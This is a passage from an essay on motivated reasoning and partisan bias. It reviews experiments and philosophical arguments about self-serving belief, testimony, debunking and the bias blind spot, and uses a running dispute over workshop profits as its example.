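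Tappin and colleagues' criticism doesn't affect the experiments on debaters, mock litigants and forensic experts, because participants were randomly assigned to sides, so the two groups should have started with the same beliefs on average. It does apply to studies of political reasoning, because people's politics aren't randomly assigned. But the criticism doesn't show that political wishes have no effect, since the results of a confounded experiment are compatible with an effect or with none.

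### Messages that contain no news

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) tested for such wishes in people who already had opinions. He put questions with numerical answers to about 1,000 Americans. For example, he told them that the rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

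Suppose a participant says 50. The computer then tells her either that the true answer is greater than 50 or that it is less. The message comes from either a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and she has to estimate the chance that it came from the truthful one.

She has said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50. She should therefore expect the truthful source to say "greater" half the time, and the lying source to do so half the time too. If she began by thinking the two sources equally likely, the probability that a "greater" message is truthful is

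(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5,

and it is the same for a "less" message. It makes no difference how strongly she holds her opinions, or where she got them, because the computer compares the answer with her own guess. But she may still prefer one message. Thaler assumed that Republicans would like to hear that the murder rate under Obama was higher than they had thought, and that Democrats would like to hear that it was lower.

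On average, participants thought a message that suited their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. Thaler found this effect on eight of the nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and refugees, and it was larger among strong partisans. Messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. Thaler got the same results with new participants a year later.

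On the political topics, participants also trusted the lying source more than the truthful one, by 6 points. This makes sense if their wishes had already affected their guesses. When a guess is too high, the truthful source says the answer is lower and the lying source says it is higher still. Someone who guessed too high because she wanted the answer to be high will prefer the lie.

One objection is that participants may not have understood what it means for a number to be as likely too high as too low. But the effect was about the same for guesses exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they gave. A more serious objection is that participants may have guessed hastily, then moved nearer to their party's view when the second screen made them reconsider. They would then look biased although they were only correcting a careless answer. Thaler replies that participants spent no longer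 on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). That doesn't fully answer the objection, because either kind of message could have led to the same second thoughts.

Thaler's experiment is still the best evidence here that people's wishes affect their political judgment independently of their prior beliefs. It doesn't show how much wishes matter when people have real evidence, since its messages contained none. Thaler lists eight earlier experiments that gave people partly reliable good or bad news. Three found that people responded more to the good news, and five did not.

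### Are clever people more partisan?

If people reason as advocates for their party, cleverer people might be better at it. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested this in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They measured numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully, and then gave each participant a small table of results to interpret.

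In some versions, the table showed how many people's rashes had got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Suppose that 200 of the people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 of those who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71 per cent of the people who used the cream got better, against 83 per cent of those who didn't. Someone who noticed only that 200 is more than 80, or more than 100, might decide that the cream works. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both of these shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

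In the other versions, the same numbers showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The more numerate participants did much better on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, answers divided along political lines, most widely among the most numerate participants. They seemed to work carefully through the table when the tempting answer went against their politics, and to accept the tempting answer when it didn't.

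The finding became well known because it suggests that teaching people to reason better could make political disagreements worse. But it has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) failed to replicate the finding while testing a way to reduce the bias. A guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters argued that replications might fail because their samples were too small or didn't represent Americans well.

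In 2021, Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Later researchers describe its result differently. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), three of whose four members had worked on the replication, say in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* that it did not reproduce the original finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count it among three studies with mixed results. They also list six failed replications and one independent success, in Australia.

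Stagnaro and colleagues then ran a test using the original numbers and a national probability sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many people as in the original study. Before relying on the sample, they confirmed with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. Each participant interpreted a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

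Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when the right answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 among the more numerate. This was the reverse of the original finding, although the contrast wasn't statistically significant. Only the results on taxation at all resembled the original finding, and they weren't significant either.

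Stagnaro and colleagues also asked what people already believed about the topic. Adjusting for these beliefs reduced the effect of politics only slightly, to 8.1 points. Wishes may not explain all of the remaining effect. When the tempting answer conflicts with someone's politics, she may look at the table again because she dislikes the answer or because it surprises her. Surveys measure prior beliefs only roughly, so surprise could explain more of the effect than this adjustment removes.

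McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook also found little sign that better reasoners use their ability to defend their party's view of science. Better reasoners were generally more favourable to scientific conclusions, and Democrats and Republicans disagreed much less about contentious scientific issues than people usually suppose.

It may be too early to drop the idea altogether. In *Sorting fact from fiction*, a survey experiment from April 2026, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their own positions. But on some topics, higher ability went with more motivated judgment. Cefala and colleagues suggest that complex topics encourage it and simple ones discourage it. This is plausible, since a complicated question gives clever people more material for arguing their side, but the pattern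 appeared only when topics were analysed separately. The evidence so far is against a general rule that intelligence makes partisans more biased, though it may do so on some questions.

### Personal gain and group loyalty

Thaler's participants favoured their party even though they had nothing obvious to gain by it. They answered online, where no fellow partisan would see their answers, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning $10.

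Two of the workshop's joiners, say, agree with Karim that profit comes from work. One hopes to be made foreman if Karim wins the argument. The other will be no better off either way, but he makes furniture for a living and doesn't like to hear that furniture makers matter less than investors. Both would use the same arguments, although only the first is after a promotion.

Kahan and colleagues think that group loyalty is often in a person's interest. One voter's beliefs about global warming don't affect the climate, so being wrong does her no harm. But if she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust, and perhaps some work. In that sense her loyalty is self-interested too, even if she expects no promotion from it.

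An interest that broad is hard to test for, so political researchers have often asked the narrower question of whether people's opinions follow their own material interests. Around 1990, the political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed many American surveys and concluded that the link is usually weak. For instance, white parents whose own children faced busing to desegregate schools were hardly more opposed to busing than other white people. General outlooks, such as party loyalty and racial attitudes, predicted opinions much better. The link was stronger in some cases where people had a clear and substantial stake, as homeowners did in property taxes and smokers in cigarette taxes.

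The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban replied in *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014) that researchers had defined interests too narrowly. People who have casual sex, for example, have a practical stake in access to contraception and abortion, whether or not it affects their income. Weeden and Kurzban also objected to the common practice of comparing people who share a party and an ideology. If people's interests helped them choose a party, that comparison hides part of their interests' effect.

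This objection also applies to one of Thaler's findings. After controlling for party preference, Thaler found that income, race, sex, age, education and religion had hardly any effect on which messages people wanted to believe. This suggests that people were defending their party rather than themselves. But a rich man may have joined his party because it promised him lower taxes, and he would then appear in the results only as a partisan.

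The dispute is partly about definitions, since Weeden and Kurzban count as interests many things that Sears and Funk leave out. But it is also about how people acquire their loyalties, which is hard to learn from a survey taken at one moment. Either way, asking what a person stands to gain from a particular policy will miss much of why she argues for it.

### Deferring to people we trust

People may also agree with their group simply because they rely on it for information. In *Culturing Belief*, a chapter of *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) describes a nineteenth-century expedition to cross Australia that ran short of food. The local Yandruwandha people gave the explorers cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers, apparently uneasy about depending on people they considered inferior, then tried to make the cakes themselves, but didn't know to roast the seeds first to remove toxins. The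 only survivor was a man who kept accepting help from the Yandruwandha.

Levy argues that people live by knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone and that they often can't explain. Native Americans had long cooked corn with wood ash, lime or ground seashells, which prevented pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. When visitors asked why, the cooks often said only that it was their custom. Corn spread to Europe without the custom, and pellagra followed. Doctors did not identify the cause until the 1910s.

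Anyone who left out the ash because nobody could give her a good reason for adding it would have made herself ill. Levy concludes that it is better to defer to a practice that has built up over generations than to analyse it. Children seem ready to defer. When an experimenter used a rake the wrong way up to pull in sweets, children tended to copy her, while chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets.

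Levy holds that such deference is more rational than it seems. A voter who can't check a climate model may believe what the people she trusts believe, much as she trusts other people about bridges. If a stranger presses her for reasons, she may give bad ones and sound like an advocate with a weak case. But those reasons didn't convince her in the first place, and she need not have distorted any evidence.

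Unlike political errors, however, bad ways of preparing corn made people ill, so they had some tendency to die out. A party can be wrong about tariffs for decades without its voters being able to tell, since the mistake causes nothing as noticeable as pellagra. And if whoever chose the party's position stood to gain from it, deference can spread a self-serving belief among people who gain nothing from it.

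Deference doesn't explain Thaler's results either. Whatever participants had learned from the people they trusted should already have affected their first guesses, and the messages came from a computer.

### Learning from one's own actions

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalisation, which looks harder to defend than deference. He focuses mainly on people who act first, then think of beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and finally adopt them.

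The last step, in which people believe their own excuses, is harder to explain than why they offer them to others. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between holiday destinations such as Greece and Thailand. They came to like whichever place they thought they had chosen. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and desires don't fit what they have done, so they change those beliefs and desires to feel better. Cushman accepts this but says it doesn't explain why people evolved to feel that way, just as saying that people eat because they are hungry doesn't explain why they get hungry.

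Cushman answers that people do many sensible things without reasoning, out of instinct, habit or social custom, and can learn from them afterwards. A crawling baby draws back from a drop by instinct. If it then works out what belief would have made drawing back sensible, it can conclude that heights are dangerous, and use that conclusion in situations its instinct doesn't cover. The belief didn't cause the baby to draw back, so it is a fiction as an explanation, but it is true and useful.

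The inference resembles Bayes' rule applied to one's own behaviour:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

A belief becomes more probable if it would have made the action likely, but it also has to be plausible to begin with. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible, but she already has good reason to think that animals can't use crossbows.

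Ruth settled on £60,000 while she was angry. She may have been angry about something unfair that she had noticed but not put into words, for example that only she would have lost her savings if the workshop had failed. If so, looking for a justification on Sunday could have helped her work out what it was. But she was also worried about her overdraft, so feeling that she deserved more would have been convenient whether or not she did.

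Ruth's case shows a limit to Cushman's defence. Instincts evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce. A baby that avoids cliffs benefits because cliffs are dangerous, but a person who claims a large share benefits from getting it, whether or not it is fair. Cushman says rationalisation can supply both true beliefs and useful desires. Ruth could safely infer from her anger that she wants more money, but not that she has earned it.

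Even where the behaviour is sound, people may learn the wrong lesson from it. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant women to eat certain sea creatures, many of them toxic. Cushman suggests that a woman might conclude that these foods are dangerous and also keep them from her baby and from sick people. But Levy reports that one reason people gave for the custom was that a woman who ate shark might have a child with rough skin. That belief would keep her from eating shark while pregnant, but not from feeding it to someone who was sick.

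Cushman accepts that people also rationalise to persuade others. He shows that rationalising could improve people's beliefs on average. To show that it does, researchers would have to follow people's rationalisations over time and count how many turned out to be right.

### Beliefs that serve nobody

Some beliefs have a simpler origin than any of these theories suggests. In *Belief*, the philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum point out that people are more likely to believe a claim merely because they have heard it before. Repetition even makes people rate "The Earth is a perfect square" as slightly less false, though nobody has an interest in believing it. In another study, seeing a fake headline once roughly doubled how often people later judged it true, even when it had come with a warning.

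Porot and Mandelbaum explain this by supposing that people automatically accept whatever they take in and reject it only with effort, which they may not make if they are busy or distracted. Once people have a belief, they often revise it sensibly. Someone who thinks that the Amazon is the longest river in the world will readily give up the idea when shown evidence for the Nile. People resist only if the evidence threatens a belief central to how they see themselves.

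Porot and Mandelbaum use these observations against three theories that they consider too cynical about belief: epistemic vigilance, the market for rationalisations, and the theory that people hold beliefs to signal loyalty to a group. They accept that people can be suspicious and that some beliefs act as signals. But most beliefs, such as the belief that a pair of trousers is too warm for the weather, have little to do with persuading or pleasing anyone. And a person who adopts beliefs to please her friends must already have some accurate beliefs about what pleases them. Many animals also seem to have beliefs, although they don't exchange arguments.

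Mercier and Sperber could accept much of this, since they were only explaining why people give reasons. So could Williams, who was writing about beliefs that people want to hold. The effects of repetition are harder to reconcile with the idea that people carefully screen what they hear. But it is sometimes reasonable to be influenced by repetition, because a claim that many people make independently is more likely to be true.

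Ruth's sister has told her every week for a year that Ruth built the business. Ruth may believe it partly because of the repetition, as she might believe anything else she had heard fifty times. Karim has heard the claim only from Ruth, so he attributes her belief to self-interest. He has repeated this explanation to the staff often enough that they are starting to believe it.

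## When a speaker's motive counts against an argument

Karim may be right about why Ruth believes she built the business, but she may still have built it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, and chemists don't reject the structure for that reason. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. A related fallacy, the appeal to a speaker's circumstances, is answering an argument by pointing out what the speaker stands to gain. Karim commits it when he replies to Ruth's case for £60,000 by saying, "You would think that, you put up the money."

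Yet people consider motives all the time, and they are often right to. If a man selling a used car says that the engine has never given any trouble, the buyer has only his word, which is less reliable because he wants the sale. His motive matters less if he says that the tyres are new, because she can look at them herself.

### Taking someone's word

Listeners have to rely on a speaker's honesty and competence when the speaker gives testimony, but they can judge an argument itself if they can check its premises and steps. Karim switched from testimony to argument when he stopped asking Ruth to trust him about the price of oak and told her about the supplier's yards.

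A calculation shows how much a motive can take away from testimony. Suppose the staff want to know whether the workshop's biggest customer, a hotel, first came because of Ruth. They think it 50 per cent likely. A woman who used to do the hotel's buying, and who has nothing to gain, says that it did. Her memory is good but not perfect, so she would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the staff should now believe it with a probability of

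(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose that they hear it only from Ruth. She would certainly say it if it were true, but she would also say it with probability 0.9 if it were false. The answer is then

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 1/1.9,

or about 53 per cent. Ruth is even more likely than the buyer to say it when it is true. Her word counts for little because she would probably have said the same thing anyway.

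Once the staff allow for Ruth's motive, they should return almost to the view they held before she spoke, but they shouldn't become more doubtful than they were then. If they conclude that the hotel can't have come because of her, since she is so keen to say that it did, they commit the genetic fallacy. They would learn much more from a denial, because on these figures she always claims the hotel when the claim is true, so they could then be sure that it hadn't come because of her.

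The staff have to guess the figure of 0.9, and most of the disagreement will be about that guess. If Ruth is proud but fairly honest, and would make the claim only three times in ten if it were false, her word should raise their belief to 77 per cent. Someone who says only that "she has an interest" hasn't estimated how likely she would be to make the claim if it were false.

### What the advocate left out

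Suppose Ruth then shows the staff an email in which the hotel's manager thanks her for the conversation that made him choose the workshop. The staff ring the manager, who confirms that he wrote it. They no longer need to trust Ruth about the email, which would be equally good evidence if it had come from someone they knew to be dishonest.

A proof gives them even more independence from her. If its premises are true and each step follows, the conclusion is true, and nothing Ruth has kept to herself can change that. Her motive may still affect what she chooses to prove. For example, she can prove that she put up two thirds of the money while Karim is asking whether money should decide the shares. And only people who can follow the proof gain this independence. If it runs to a hundred pages of accounting, most of the staff will have to rely on somebody else's word that it works, so they will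 again have to consider who that person is.

Other evidence can also weaken what a document seems to show. The manager's email is genuine, but there may be an earlier one in which he admires a table that Karim made.

Suppose that ten customers have written letters about why they came, and that each letter, like the ten remarks Ruth considered earlier, has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. If the staff pick one at random and it supports Ruth's belief that most customers come because of her, they should raise their confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. But suppose Ruth reads all ten and shows them, unaltered, one that supports her belief. If her belief is true, the chance that she will find at least one such letter is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99 per cent. If it is false, the chance is still 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 per cent. After reading the letter she chose, the staff should therefore be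 only 50.1 per cent confident.

Ruth's listeners can do better if they know how many letters there are. If she shows them four of the ten, and they are sure she would have shown them every letter that helped her, they can infer that the other six didn't. That brings them to 31 per cent, the same figure they would have reached from a fair count of all ten. Knowing her motive helps them read the evidence correctly. Usually, though, listeners don't know how much evidence the speaker had to choose from, and they depend on someone with the opposite interest to find the rest.

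An impartial speaker can also be chosen by someone who is biased. Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) mentions a juror who knows that an attorney will look for experts who support her side. The juror may sometimes give an expert's testimony less weight without thinking the expert is biased. The attorney would probably not have called an expert who disagreed with her.

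### Explaining a view away

The writer C. S. Lewis thought that his contemporaries appealed to motives far too often. In *Bulverism*, an essay from the 1940s, he invented a man called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that, instead of refuting an opponent, he could assume the opponent was wrong and explain how the error had come about.

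Lewis insisted that "you must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to work through the sum herself, because studying the man's psychology can't show whether he is right. If the sum is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask whether he got it wrong because he wanted the money.

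This advice works for claims anybody can check, such as those about triangles and bank balances, but it is too strict for testimony. The staff can discount Ruth's word about the hotel without first showing that she is wrong, because they are only deciding how much support her word provides. Lewis's complaint does apply if they treat the discount as evidence that she is wrong, since removing every reason to believe a claim doesn't provide a reason to think it false.

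### Learning where one's own belief came from

People can also apply these explanations to their own beliefs. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) starts with an innocent case. White believes that a friend called Tom has a baby boy because White remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory both explains and supports the belief, since Owen is usually a boy's name. An explanation is worrying when it includes nothing that would support the belief, such as "you just believe that because your parents did".

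The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a worry of this kind. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

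Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should change someone's mind. It shouldn't always, because irrelevant factors have influenced nearly everything we believe. But the philosopher Ronald Dworkin went too far when he suggested that people with good reasons for a belief can simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it.

Vavova argues against Dworkin by imagining a woman who takes part in an experiment. She watches a short video, reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, finds the evidence that they do overwhelming, and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to say that half the participants saw a video with subliminal images that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that everyone who saw those images came to believe what they suggested. The experimenters can't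 say which video she saw. It would be absurd for her to reply that pets do help, that she believes they do, and that she must therefore have been lucky enough to see the harmless video.

The email makes it probable, rather than merely possible, that someone tampered with her judgment. Vavova puts the chance at 50 per cent, but it should be higher, because everyone who saw the images was convinced and presumably some of the others were not. If half of the others were convinced, two thirds of the people who now believe in pet therapy saw the images.

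Vavova concludes from this that people should revise their confidence in a belief, as far as they can, if they have good reason to think it mistaken and that reason is independent of the belief and the arguments for it. Cohen had thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers, so he had reason to suspect that the mistake might be his own. But if he had known that Harvard's professors were spellbinding and Oxford's were dull, he could have concluded that Harvard's students were more likely to have been led astray, and kept his belief.

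White is suspicious of rules about independent reasons. A rule that people must independently establish their own reliability would lead them to doubt everything, because nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them. Vavova also rejects that rule but defends a weaker one, under which people need to revise their beliefs only when they have a positive reason to think they have gone wrong. White also argues that these worries are really about disagreement, since Cohen was troubled by clever people at Harvard who thought otherwise. Vavova answers that everyone could share the same bias, or fall under the same dictator's propaganda, and would then have reason to worry even though nobody disagreed.

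Vavova considers a version of Cohen who has built everything he believes on this one distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge it by, so the weaker rule doesn't require him to doubt it. Awkwardly, the rule would also exempt a fanatic who had connected all his beliefs to a single conviction, while a more ordinary believer would have to reconsider. Few people's beliefs all depend on one conviction, but some people's come close.

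Ruth has no such excuse, because the experiments on bargaining give her a reason to doubt her view of the profits that doesn't depend on any theory of profit. She also knows which way her interest probably biased her, and Vavova points out that people often don't know this. She can't learn from the experiments how much to revise her view, because they measured other people in other disputes.

### Calling an opponent biased

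Doubting oneself is unpleasant, and most people would rather find a reason to doubt the other side. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick discussed politics patiently and at length without ever agreeing. As Ballantyne recounts, Putnam eventually decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" prevented Nozick from seeing certain things. This let Putnam take a clever opponent's disagreement less seriously.

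Ballantyne calls this debunking, and accepts that it is sometimes reasonable, depending on how the debunker knows that the other person is biased. The debunker can't simply reason that I am right, so you are wrong, so something must be distorting your judgment, because that would allow anyone to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them, including people who know far more. Occasionally the evidence is so strong that only bias could explain why an informed person rejects it, as with members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen the photographs from space, but in most disputes that people care about, the evidence isn't that strong.

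A known source of bias is a better basis for discounting an opinion. Suppose you are at a high-school music contest and are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because fathers generally overrate their children. But if he also judges such contests for a living and has been specially trained to avoid favouring his own students, you have much less reason to discount what he says. Ballantyne argues that when people disagree with us, we look for whatever might have biased them and rarely for anything that might have corrected the bias.

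Another way to debunk an opponent is to feel sure that one is neutral and conclude that the opponent must be biased. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended something like this, saying that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many other academics, though he admits this makes him sound "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne compares people who reason this way to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where pilots often run short of oxygen, which impairs their reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. A pilot who knows this shouldn't trust her fuel calculations just because they seem right. She needs something like an oxygen meter, and people who feel unbiased usually have no comparable way to check whether they are.

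### The bias blind spot

The comparison depends on research into the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. The psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross first tested for it in 2002. Their participants read short descriptions of biases, such as the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances, and rated how much they showed each one. They also rated the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport, depending on the study. On the whole, they rated themselves as less biased. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the main findings in preregistered experiments.

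In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) investigated what causes people to see themselves as less biased than others. In their first experiment, 653 Canadians and Americans each considered seven biases from a list of fourteen and rated themselves and the average survey respondent on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for others, and the gap appeared for all fourteen biases. Participants gave the highest ratings, both to others (5.08) and to themselves (4.66), for judging political candidates by whether their policies would serve one's own interests.

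The experimenters then told participants that 70 to 80 per cent of people consistently rate themselves as better than average, and asked how they would score on the most objective measures available. Fifty-eight per cent said their scores would match their own ratings. The rest divided almost evenly between those who thought they had rated themselves too highly and those who thought they had been too modest.

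If everyone had judged accurately, the two averages should have been about the same, since the participants were the survey's respondents. But the gap doesn't show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. Ballantyne cites research in which people cynically expected others to be more biased than those others actually were, so at least part of the mistake may lie in how people judge others.

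In a second experiment, Mandel and colleagues tested whether people with the largest blind spots really are less biased. They had 404 people attempt tasks that measured six biases and rate themselves and others for bias, with other tasks in between. On average, people rated themselves 4.36 and others 4.84. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots. But on five of the six tasks, people who saw a bigger difference between themselves and others were no less biased than anyone else.

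Ballantyne relies on another explanation, that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal it, and in others by watching what they do. Mandel and colleagues found only weak support for this. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave, even when judging themselves, and differences in method accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in blind spots. This isn't a very good test, though, because participants could only report how they had made their judgments by introspection.

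The explanation that fit the results best is more mundane. People read in the questionnaires that psychologists have found a certain bias, and are then asked how biased the average person is. Anyone who believes the description will rate the average person fairly high, but she has learned nothing about herself in particular. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while 50 per cent rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent. Pronin and colleagues had also found that people rated their parents no more biased than themselves, which makes sense if the questionnaire mainly affects judgments of strangers. But people's fondness for their parents could also explain that result, and Mandel and colleagues didn't test whether the gap disappeared without the descriptions.

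If that explanation is right, the blind spot partly results from how psychologists ask about it, and Ballantyne's pilot has less reason to fear that she is short of oxygen. In Vavova's terms, her error may be possible but not probable. But questionnaires seem unlikely to explain the whole effect. People in the mock lawsuit who were warned about self-serving bias expected it in their opponents but went on as before themselves. Fumerton would still need evidence of his neutrality besides his own sense of it, and critics of reason who exempt themselves from their criticism need the same.

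People readily admit to some biases. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people held some beliefs because they thought it morally good to hold them, knew that they lacked evidence, and felt justified anyway. In these cases they didn't show the usual blind spot of thinking others more biased than themselves. Ruth may know that she believes her sister's account of the business out of loyalty, and think the loyalty does her credit. If so, Karim would gain nothing by pointing it out.

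### Who looks biased, and to whom

Even someone who tried to apply suspicion evenly would have trouble, because it is hard to tell who is biased about a subject without having a view of the subject. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, holds that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from an objective norm. To recognize such a departure, an observer needs some idea of what the norm is. The joiner who thinks that profit comes from work considers Karim fair-minded and Ruth greedy. According to Kelly, our opinions on a topic affect whom we consider biased about it, and it is partly rational that they do.

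Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a critical review of the book, objects that the definition is too wide. A basketball referee who misunderstands a rule, and misapplies it equally often to both teams, departs systematically from the rules but isn't biased. The objection seems right, but it makes little difference to Ruth's case, because nobody suspects her of misunderstanding a rule in a way that hurts her and Karim equally.

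The more important dispute is over what two people should do when each can accuse the other of bias. Kelly thinks their positions may not be equal, because someone who is in fact unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to resist doubt, other things being equal. The review replies with the example of Truenorth, a man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun round, he points north every time, but the review argues that he is no more rational in believing he has done so than someone who guesses correctly. Kelly still defends the claim in *Bias defended*, but in *In defense of bias* (2025) grants that the credibility of some of the book's claims depends on further empirical research.

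Even if Kelly is right, Ruth can't make much use of it, because a biased person and an unbiased one can be equally sincere in claiming to be unbiased. Kelly recognises this and suggests that people who start with accurate views of a subject may become more accurate, because they tend to trust the right sources, while people who start with biased views may become less accurate, because they tend to trust the wrong ones. Ruth, for example, came to think less of the student who surveyed the workshop's customers, and she may not trust the student's next survey enough to read it.

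Deans and journal editors step aside from decisions in which they have an interest. Ballantyne would like to apply the same remedy to beliefs, though he isn't sure how it would work. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, points out that people often have to judge how well they have reasoned. Ruth could let an accountant divide the £90,000, but she would still have to decide for herself whether the accountant had been fair.

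## The critics of reason and the demand that they include themselves

Suppose the accountant tells Ruth and Karim that nobody can judge fairly where money is concerned. Ruth could reasonably ask whether that includes accountants, who charge by the hour and profit from disputes. Critics of human reason have faced the same question since at least the 1840s. Some claimed to be exempt, while others cheerfully admitted that they were not.

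### Marx, Engels and Nietzsche

In *The German Ideology*, begun in 1845, Marx and Engels attacked the Young Hegelians, German philosophers who thought that false ideas, above all religious ones, were what held people down. Marx and Engels compared them to a man who believed that people drown only because they have the idea of gravity in their heads, and who spent his life trying to rid them of it.

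In Marx and Engels's own account, people's ideas grow out of the way they make a living. The class that controls a society's production also controls most of what people write and teach, so its ideas prevail, and those ideas express the arrangements that keep it in charge. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. A landlord who has always lived on rent may find it obvious that property is sacred. Marx and Engels apply this suspicion to law, morality, religion and philosophy, and to classes more than to individuals, so a man can hold the ideas of his class without gaining anything by them himself. They are harshest about philosophers. When Hegel's system broke up, they say, "the industrialists of philosophy" each took a piece to sell, and when the market was full they adulterated the goods and falsified the labels. This picture resembles Williams's market for rationalisations but is much more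 insulting.

Marx and Engels also complain that none of these philosophers had thought to ask how their criticism was connected with "their own material surroundings". This is a demand for consistency, and Marx and Engels have to meet it too. Engels's father was part-owner of a Manchester cotton mill and Marx's was a lawyer, so their theory would lead us to expect them to hold different opinions. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), they say that some middle-class thinkers go over to the workers because they have come to understand the movement of history as a whole. But this explains the exceptions by saying that these thinkers are right, and any Young Hegelian could have said the same of himself.

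*The German Ideology* has a better answer, which is to trust observation. Marx and Engels say they start from real people and the conditions in which they live, and that anyone can verify these premises "in a purely empirical way". If so, it doesn't matter what class Marx and Engels came from. This answer works well for the claim that people must produce food before they can philosophise, but much less well for the claim that the leading ideas of an age express the position of its ruling class, because it is hard to say what observation would count against that.

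In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche traces thinkers' ideas to their character. He says philosophers start from a prejudice, usually "their heart's desire abstracted and refined", then find arguments for it and pretend to have reached it by cold logic. He calls every great philosophy an involuntary autobiography. To understand how a philosopher arrived at a remote metaphysical claim, he thinks, a reader should ask what morality the philosopher is aiming at. He says the Stoics, for instance, read their own severe morals into nature and then told people to live according to it. He even suspects that physicists like to talk about laws of nature because, as democrats, they want everything to be equal before the law.

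He allows a partial exception for scholars and "really scientific men". A scholar may have a drive for knowledge that runs like a small clock, undisturbed by the rest of him, because his real interests are in his family, making money or politics. He hardly cares whether he becomes a chemist or an expert on mushrooms. This is a sensible account of how someone could be impartial, since a person with no stake in an answer has no reason to distort it. But scholars acquire a stake in an answer once they publish it, and the law students began to lean towards their assigned side in less than an hour.

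Nietzsche claims no exemption for himself. He offers a rival to the physicists' reading of nature, in which there are no laws and every power goes as far as it can. He imagines someone objecting that this is only an interpretation too, and replies, "well, so much the better". This reply is consistent, but it gives no reason to prefer his reading to the physicists'.

Nietzsche seems to trust courage. He says that a psychologist who traces good impulses back to bad ones has to overcome an unconscious resistance in his own heart. An unwelcome conclusion deserves a little extra credit, because the thinker had a motive to avoid it. But Nietzsche also describes the people who reach this conclusion as daring travellers, which gives a certain kind of reader a strong motive to accept it.

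### Mannheim, Foucault and Gray

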